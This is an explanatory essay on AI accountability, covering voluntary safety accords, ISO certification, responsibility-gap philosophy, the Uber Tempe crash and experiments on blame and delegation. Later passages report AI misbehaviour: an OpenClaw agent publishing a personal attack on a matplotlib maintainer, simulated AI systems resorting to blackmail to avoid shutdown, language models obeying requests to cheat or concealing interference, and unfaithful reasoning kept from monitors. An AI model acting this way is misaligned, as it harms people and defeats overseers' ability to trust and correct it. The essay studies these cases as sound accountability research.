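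A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In Bovens's terms, the administration can act as an informal forum, because it can question and embarrass a company that broke its commitments. Whether it does so depends on current politics, and people harmed by a system have no right to start the process.

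Critics say that the accord lacks enforcement and that its audit requirement is vague. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the competitive pressures that lead developers to make unsafe decisions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not specify who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator, another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both could say they had complied. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) likewise calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from cheaper and less careful competitors.

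Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, and an auditor wrote the second article, so both have a commercial interest in professional standards that would favour established firms, but their point still holds. The Digital Services Act already settles some of these questions for platforms. For example, it bars auditors who have recently sold the company related services. The accord's signatories could adopt that rule without waiting for a law.

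Supporters see the accord as a beginning. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a positive step in many ways that leaves other questions about governance unanswered. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord includes a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. However, Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any.

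Microsoft, which is not among the six signatories, wants more than the accord provides. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes combining developers' own evaluations with independent assessments and government tests, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. It argues that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release. A company's internal audit would then prepare it for a decision that someone else makes.

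### What an ISO certificate shows

A company can also follow a voluntary standard. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation that adopts it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects problems it finds.

The standard requires internal audits "at planned intervals". The auditors check whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of the standard, and whether staff follow the system. The organisation must define the criteria and scope of each audit, choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, report the results to the relevant managers and keep evidence of the work. Senior management must consider the results when it reviews the system.

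These requirements are looser than those for a corporate internal audit function. The auditors do not have to report to the board, and a small company can use employees from another department or hire an outsider. The standard also does not require auditors to test a model. An auditor could confirm that the company assessed its CV software for bias, recorded the result and assigned someone to deal with it, without repeating the assessment.

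An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which examines its management system, usually returns every year and renews the certificate after three. The certificate shows that an outsider found a working system for managing AI within a stated scope, not that a particular product is safe, fair or accurate. Companies with the same certificate may also have accepted very different levels of risk, because each sets many of its own objectives.

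A certificate's scope can also be narrow. A company might get certification for the department that runs its chatbot but not for the one that trains its models. AI developers often display ISO certificates alongside SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess controls such as those for data security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the outside assurance developers obtain covers company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. A customer should therefore read the scope statement before relying on a certificate, and ask for test results for the product it intends to buy.

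Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit fast-changing products better than a yearly review of procedures, but they can find only the kinds of failure that testers look for.

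## Who answers when many people share in a harm?

A law or a certificate can require a company to assign responsibilities, but dozens of people, possibly at several companies, may contribute to a single harm. If CV-screening software wrongly rejects an applicant, the cause could lie with the people who collected the training data, the engineers who built the model, the employer that chose the cut-off score or the recruiter who never opened the applicant's file. Each of them can blame the others and be partly right.

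### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues updated the barriers for machine learning in 2022.

A harm has "many hands" behind it if so many people contributed that it is hard to tell who is to blame. The person closest to an accident often did not make the decision that led to it. In machine learning, one team may define the prediction task, another train the model and a third monitor it in use. Many teams also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If the product treats some group badly, the model's maker may be at fault for not stating the model's limits, or the team for not checking that it suited their purpose. Cooper and colleagues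 consider tracing such harms a hard but solvable technical problem.

Programmers have long treated bugs as natural hazards that are nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a model that relies on statistics will always make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is right 94% of the time. It would give 600 wrong results among 10,000 patients, and its developers could call all of them expected. If accuracy later fell, they could call that a bug, even if they had neglected to test the detector on the kinds of patients the hospital treats.

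Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet causes harm but intends nothing. Engineers may also blame an error rate, attributing a missed tumour to the 6% of cases in which the detector fails, even though someone decided that 94% was good enough. Or they may blame chance, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can change how well it detects tumours. But they could have trained several versions and compared them.

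Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for harm in their licences. Some also use trade secrecy to keep auditors out. Others accuse users of misusing a product when its design or instructions misled them. Cooper and colleagues say this happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

Cooper and colleagues recommend weakening these barriers with standards of care for developers and audits at every stage of development. They also support strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it even if nobody can show fault. Victims would then not have to trace the error, but the company would still need to investigate to learn what to fix.

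### The argument for a responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make responsible people hard to find. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes there is nobody to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
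3. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than the operator or works where no expert is available.
4. Such a machine can therefore cause harm over which nobody had enough control.
5. It would be unfair to hold anybody responsible for that harm.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss a meeting at great cost to the business. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to change its moral practices and laws to deal with the responsibility gap.

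The fourth step is the weak point. Although the manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait, it could foresee that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting, and it could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning. This concession matters a great deal for organisations, because they mainly decide whether to release a system, and with what limits and warnings.

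### Several gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | A car with automated driving has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
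| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to citizens | A private contractor will not disclose why its welfare software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | Awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

These gaps need different remedies. A model that doctors can understand would help with the diagnosis but would not change the manager's attitude. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large bureaucracies created gaps in culpability long before machine learning.

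Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap altogether. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, and there is still no gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, similarly hold that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

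Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that anyone has shown when responsibility gaps occur, though he does not rule them out. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way she could not have predicted, but she is still to blame because she was negligent. A gap could therefore arise only if everyone involved had taken proper care, and people who believe in gaps have to explain what blame a machine's autonomy would remove in that case. Königs also argues that any gaps that do occur are little cause for concern.

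This is a strong reply to Matthias, since a company then cannot plead ignorance of risks it never looked for. But Königs deliberately gives his engineer sole charge of designing, building and operating the vehicle. In a company, a risk may go unexamined because each team reasonably believed that another team was examining it.

### Answering without being to blame

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a victim's family is entitled to an explanation even if nobody did anything wrong. He discusses a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of the driver to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

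On Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Suppose an engineer writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, and the sensors register a brief gap in fog as a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. The car speeds up and skids, which would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. The engineer and the owner are both answerable, even if neither is at fault.

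Testers, safety consultants and executives may be answerable for the same crash, so Kiener thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. This abundance is a problem because holding everybody answerable is impractical and singling out a few people is arbitrary. One solution is for someone to volunteer, because questioning a person who has agreed to answer is not arbitrary. A company can arrange this in advance by appointing someone who accepts the role.

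Some philosophers deny that people can be answerable without fault. David Shoemaker holds that the lorry driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. An organisation need not settle this dispute before deciding that someone will explain what happened. Kiener's account also allows for blame if the explanation shows that someone was careless.

### When the organisation is at fault

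An organisation can also be responsible for a decision that none of its members would have made alone. Philip Pettit defends this idea in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). Suppose a company releases hiring software only if it passes three checks, and three managers vote on each check separately.

| | Is the test data good enough? | Is the gap between groups acceptable? | Does human review work? | Would this manager release it? |
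|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company releases it |

Every manager thinks the software should not be released, but the voting procedure leads to its release. If the software then harms applicants, each manager can truthfully claim to have had doubts and voted honestly. The company is still at fault if it adopted the procedure without checking whether it could override everyone's doubts.

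Blaming only the company may make its employees less careful. Pettit therefore holds that an organisation's responsibility adds to that of its members rather than replacing it. In the example, an investigator could still ask who designed the procedure, and whether any of the managers noticed the result and kept quiet.

### An agent whose operator nobody could find

AI agents can make it harder to find even the first person to ask about a harm. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for autonomous agents, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him.

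The agent had a human-sounding identity, with a blog and social media account, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. OpenClaw's makers had encouraged such personas with a default agent template that includes the line "You're becoming someone", and their licence disclaims all liability.

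Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the OpenClaw case to test a list of 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability cannot be achieved. They drew the list from 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals. The conditions include agents that create other agents, systems that act faster than people can supervise them, and staff who are formally responsible for a system but have no power over it. They found 17 of the 20 in this case.

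That count is weak evidence about AI systems in general, because Nguyen and colleagues chose an unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources. Their claim that accountability is unachievable "regardless of effort" also needs qualifying, because they accept that changes to rules, incentives or working practices could resolve most of the conditions. The clearest exception is that an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. In the matplotlib case, a person was running the agent, and a rule requiring operators to register their agents would have given the volunteer someone to question.

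The interviews also showed that some people who build or run AI systems do not know about the accountability standards that apply to them, a problem that did not appear in any of the 15 papers. Publishing another standard won't help these people unless someone also trains them to use it.

### Blaming the nearest human

When responsibility is hard to trace, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had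 stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, even though the panel had misled the operators about the valve.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, published its report on the crash in 2019.

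The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. When the system recognised an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

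Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against their tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. A few months earlier Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

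Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a real duty and could have braked. But she did not decide to remove the second crew member, switch off the car's own braking or leave the recordings unwatched. The criminal case dealt with the last person who could have prevented the death, and no court tried the company for the decisions that made her the last safeguard.

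### Experiments on blame and delegation

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, they blamed the human more. Elish's account would predict this pattern, which may lead the public to demand too little of manufacturers.

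People can also receive less blame when a machine is involved. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a study in the US, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. This is consistent with the car study, because a driver could receive more blame than an automated car but less than someone driving alone. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. A manager might therefore have a selfish reason to automate an unpopular decision.

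Delegation may also affect how honestly people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the result themselves, while others had to instruct a machine to report it.

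| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving a machine exact rules | About 75% |
| By setting a machine's goal, from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

Participants who wrote exact rules had to state the lie explicitly, while those who set a goal could move a control towards "profit" and leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. Requests to cheat also rose when participants trained the machine by choosing examples for it to copy.

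In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They didn't always ask models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely than people to obey a request to cheat fully. Specific instructions against cheating reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. A company that replaces staff with AI agents may therefore lose employees who would have refused an improper order.

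The die-roll task involved small sums and no obvious victim, so the percentages do not predict how often managers would cheat. But a manager who tells an agent to "maximise revenue" is in much the same position as a participant who moved the control towards profit. A company should record such goals and name the person who set them, so that nobody can later avoid responsibility by claiming that the agent's methods were a surprise.

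### Giving each decision an owner

A company can reduce the problem of many hands by naming an owner for each important decision before anything goes wrong. The owner's job is to explain the decision and make sure that someone corrects any mistake, even if other people share the fault or the owner has none. The supplier and the employer could divide the decisions about CV software as follows.

| Decision | Owner | Power the owner needs | What the owner hands over in writing |
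|---|---|---|---|
| Which training data to use | Supplier's head of data | To reject a dataset | Known gaps in the data |
| Whether to release a version | Supplier's product director | To delay the release | Test results and unsuitable uses |
| Which cut-off score to use | Employer's head of recruitment | To change the score or switch the software off | Reasons for the score; selection rates |
| Whether to reject an applicant | Recruiter | To overrule the software | Reasons for overruling it |
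| How to answer a complaint | Employer's complaints manager | To get records from the supplier and reopen the application | Findings, sent to both companies |

Written handovers matter most between companies, because each may assume the other has checked something. A supplier might test hiring software on applicants for office jobs, and an employer might use it to hire drivers. If the handover lists the jobs the tests covered and the employer signs it, an investigator can tell whether the supplier hid a limit or the employer ignored one. The supplier should also tell the employer about every update.

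#### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many US employers use to handle job applications, tests how much responsibility the supplier bears. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

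In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning it acted on their behalf. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished this from supplying a simple tool, such as a spreadsheet an employer uses to sort candidates by its own criteria. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together.

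Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But under the first ruling's reasoning, a supplier takes on more responsibility as its software does more of the employer's job. An employer and a supplier can agree on who will pay if an applicant wins, but their contract cannot remove the applicant's rights against either of them.

#### Authority that matches the duty

Naming an owner can itself create a moral crumple zone if the owner has a title but no power. Nguyen and colleagues suggest asking whether the person formally responsible for a system has the authority to intervene. Time matters as much as authority. A recruiter who has to check 480 rejected CVs in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, so it would be unfair to blame the recruiter for missing a subtle mistake.

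An auditor should check whether the person who answers for a system has ever used their power to intervene. If a recruiter has never overruled the hiring software, the software may be very good, or the recruiter may be too busy or too afraid to disagree. To find out which, the auditor could add some obviously wrong rejections to the recruiter's queue. If the recruiter misses them for lack of time, the manager who set the workload has to answer for that.

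## Can an algorithm be morally responsible?

In 2020, Raji and colleagues ruled out holding an algorithm responsible for its decisions by stating that algorithms are not moral agents, but they gave almost no argument. Philosophers have debated the question for more than twenty years, and the systems have changed a great deal in that time. AI agents now make many decisions without waiting for anyone's approval, so it may seem natural to count the agent itself among those who answer for them.

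Moral responsibility requires more than causing something. Ice on a road causes crashes, but nobody can properly blame the ice.

### The usual conditions

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for moral responsibility. An agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement, it must have access to the information it needs, and it must control which option it takes. A dog pursues goals but makes no moral judgements, so it does not meet the first condition. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives two similar conditions, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, but thinks that both presuppose consciousness.

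| Condition | What present AI systems can do | What philosophers dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for reasons | Make plans, pursue goals and change course when given an argument | Whether the systems have intentions of their own |
| Control | Take long series of steps that nobody directs | Whether goals that engineers chose can belong to the system |
| Knowing right from wrong | Judge many everyday cases as people do | Whether this amounts to understanding |
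| Feeling | Talk about feelings, which proves little | Whether responsibility requires feeling at all |

### Causing harm without being to blame

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid most of these disputes because they don't require a moral agent to have free will, mental states or responsibility. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

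Whether something meets this test depends on how much of it an observer can see. One of their examples is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns noughts and crosses. After each game, its operator adds beads for moves that led to a win or draw and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. Someone who watches only the games sees a player that learns from experience, while someone who watches the beads sees a fixed procedure.

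Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives without being morally responsible for it. They accept that blaming a program would be ridiculous. They call the program "accountable" only in the sense that it is the source of the good or harm. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires someone to explain and justify what happened, which a program can fail to do even if it is the source.

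*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies that the designer's view matters more than the user's. If a designer can see that a fixed table controls everything the agent does, the agent is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility. This reply is harder to apply to modern models, because developers can see every number inside a model and still not know what it will do.

Floridi and Sanders show that people can evaluate and correct a system without first deciding whether it has a mind. But engineers already do this when they recall a faulty car, without needing to call the car a moral agent.

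Johnson (2006) takes a middle position in *Computer systems*. Computers are "moral entities" because people build purposes into them, but they are not moral agents. Any evaluation should therefore cover the designer, the computer and the user together. This gives an auditor the practical benefits of Floridi and Sanders's view with less risk of confusion about who is to blame.

### Reasons and control

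Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents because they lack intentions to act. In the account of action she uses, a mental state that includes an intention causes someone to do something, and this affects a being that can be helped or harmed. Computers meet most of these requirements. For example, a change inside a computer can send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. But Johnson thinks intentions to act arise from an agent's freedom, and a computer behaves from necessity, even though the people who build and deploy it do so freely.

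This argument relies on a disputed view of freedom. Many philosophers hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determined everything they do. If they are right, the fact that a machine behaves from necessity does not by itself show that it lacks freedom.

Scholars also disagree about what an intention is. List cites a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, by which something has intentions if assuming that it does is a good way to predict its behaviour. Current AI agents often pass this test. For instance, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in made sense of what hundreds of agents did by supposing that the agents wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Johnson would probably answer that the usefulness of describing a machine this way does not show that it has a mind.

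A more practical objection concerns where an agent's goals come from. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. People do not choose their genes or upbringing either, and List points out that parents do not normally answer for what their adult children do. But developers can come close to rewriting a model's values in an afternoon, which parents cannot do with an adult child.

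Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, tested this on three fairly small language models. They gave two versions of each model a little further training, one on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating drawn from Reddit communities, and the other on contrary rules written by a different AI model. The team then gave the models dilemmas and asked them to choose an action and justify it. In one, an assistant finds out that its user is hiding something from a partner. In another, a personnel administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment.

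With no special instructions, the LLaMA model that had learned the contrary rules gave self-interested justifications 85% of the time. When instructed to be honest and fair, it appealed to moral principles in every justification. When instructed to do the opposite, the original model gave self-interested justifications 85% of the time, without any extra training. These percentages are rough because each comes from about 20 hand-coded answers. The contrary rules had less effect on the Qwen model, and about 70% of its justifications still appealed to moral principles.

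People can also be persuaded to give up honesty, but one sentence rarely does it, and the next rarely restores it. If a model's values can be reversed this easily, they are hardly its own, and much of the responsibility belongs to the person who wrote the instructions. The study did not test larger models, which may hold their values more firmly. The argument from control is therefore fairly strong against the models in this experiment, but it may weaken if developers learn to make values stable.

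### Knowing right from wrong

Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. An agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Someone who sees a loaded gun pointed at a person's head, for example, must recognise that the rule against killing applies.

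Language models can now do much of this, at least in writing. In *Follow the Norm*, the original LLaMA and Qwen models matched the reference norms more than 90% of the time, but the third model, Pixtral, matched them only 39% of the time. The reference norms came from the people who labelled the data, so the test measured agreement with those people rather than moral truth.

A model can also recognise a rule and break it. Nguyen and colleagues describe simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The systems acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical but treated it as necessary. A person who reasoned like this would be more to blame than one who had not noticed the problem. If the written reasoning reflects what the system understood, ignorance of the rule is no longer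 a good reason to excuse it.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that attempts to build ethics into machines misunderstand what ethics is. In his view, a dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and what others say about it carries weight partly because of the lives they have lived. A chatbot can tell a widow that grief eases with time, but it has never grieved. This lack of experience is a good reason to doubt a machine's moral wisdom but a weaker reason to deny that it can be responsible, since people regularly blame adults who have little wisdom or experience.

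### Does responsibility require feeling?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. Such a creature could donate to charity or betray a friend without feeling anything. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble these creatures in some respects, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
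3. Only a being that can feel can value things.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

Suppose a robot offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. Véliz says the robot is only following an instruction, and the person's struggle is not a reason for it to help. The robot does not want to relieve the person's aching arms and does not know what aching arms feel like.

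Véliz also wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons, and that algorithms cannot assess the aims people give them. Those claims described the software that ranked job applicants in 2021 better than they describe current language models. A user can talk a chatbot out of a plan, and a chatbot may object to a request to target poor people with advertisements for worthless courses. Véliz could reply that the chatbot still does not care about those people, but her argument would then depend almost entirely on the claim that moral responsibility requires feeling.

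A person born without the ability to feel pain can still learn that stabbing others hurts them, and would be to blame for doing it. So an agent can be morally responsible for a harm without having felt that particular harm itself. But such a person still feels fear and grief, so the example leaves open whether an agent that felt nothing at all could care about anyone.

The claim that algorithms cannot feel is hard to test. Véliz puts the burden of proof on people who think algorithms can feel, and suggests that feeling may require a biological body. A model's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because models learn to write about feelings from text by people who have them. A company has to decide who should answer for its system without waiting for a theory of consciousness.

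#### Punishing a machine

Himma argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow similarly argues that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon responsible for a war crime, because nothing people do to it would count as punishment. He also thinks it would be unfair to put all the blame on an officer who could not control what the weapon did.

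Whether Sparrow's argument works depends on what punishment is for. If its purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. If its purpose is to prevent further harm, developers can modify an artificial agent, disconnect it or delete it without a backup, as Floridi and Sanders suggest.

But if prevention alone counted as punishment, a mechanic who replaces a car's worn brakes would be punishing the car. Punished people are also supposed to understand that the penalty is a response to what they did. A model can describe why its developers retrained it, but whether it understands what it writes is still in question. Sparrow's conclusion is convincing for present systems if responsibility requires the possibility of punishment. Someone who thinks an agent can deserve blame that nobody can deliver will reject that premise.

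### The comparison with companies

List's case for machine responsibility starts from organisations. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List thinks the company itself should have borne responsibility, on top of any its staff bore.

A company has no feelings of its own, but it can have procedures for judging whether a plan is permissible and for acting on that judgement, for instance through an ethics committee. Outsiders can challenge its conduct and get reasons in reply. List argues that if this is enough to make a company responsible, being made of electronic hardware does not in principle prevent a system from being responsible too. He did not think that the AI systems of 2021 qualified.

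He also argues that a machine does not become responsible merely because blaming it might be a convenient way to fill a responsibility gap. A hurricane is not blameworthy, even when it does great damage for which no person is to blame.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to serve as a model for the other. List himself acknowledges the important difference that people make up a company but only design and deploy an AI system. One could therefore say that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. List answers that it does not matter how an agent comes to have this ability.

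That answer is reasonable for the ability to weigh reasons, but it works less well for consequences. A fine takes money from a company, which gives its owners and managers reason to care. An AI system has no money unless someone sets it aside, and no members who would feel the loss. The comparison also cannot persuade people who doubt that companies are morally responsible. For those who accept that companies are responsible, List has shown that responsibility does not require being human, but not that any existing machine meets the conditions for it.

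### Can a model answer for itself?

People can be answerable without being at fault, so an AI system that is not to blame might still be able to explain itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* examines whether people can question an AI system, discuss its actions with it and sanction it. It concludes that today's AI too often fails on all three.

One of its examples comes from Houston, where a school district used a company's secret algorithm to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The ratings influenced pay and dismissals, but neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the algorithm had produced them. The teachers won in court, and the district then stopped using the algorithm, about ten years after introducing it.

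A chatbot that explained each rating in plain language would have helped the Houston teachers only if its explanations matched the calculation. The same applies to a language model's explanations of its own decisions, although its ability to keep answering questions makes it seem better able to account for them.

#### Do the reasons match what happened?

A model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools of carrying the 1.

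A model's explanation can also leave out something that influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified their choice without mentioning the pattern.

More recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text is also incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

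Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. An auditor can therefore trust the reasoning a model writes while doing a difficult task more than an explanation it gives afterwards.

Models may also have a limited ability to report on their own internal states. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Because he knew what he had inserted, he could check the answer. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the ability fails too often for an audit to rely on it.

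#### Judging the explanation itself

In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues treat the AI system as a "proxy actor" for the purposes of an audit, without claiming that it is a moral agent. They argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the hidden process behind it. A rationale can therefore be useful even if the model made it up afterwards.

Their results give some support to this. In one test, an auditor had to report on executives who had interfered in a decision. The original LLaMA model revealed the interference and cited transparency. The model trained on the contrary rules said the investigation had found no problems, and cited confidentiality and the company's reputation. Words typical of the training data also appeared in the models' answers, so an auditor could trace a strange rationale back to the data that caused it. The link is uncertain, however, because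 the contrary examples were longer than the ordinary ones and all came from one AI model, whose style the trained models may have copied.

The rationales also did not mention that the retrained model now cited the company's reputation because researchers had trained it on contrary rules, which is what an investigator would most want to know. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a clear and consistent justification for a harmful act may be harder to challenge than a muddled one.

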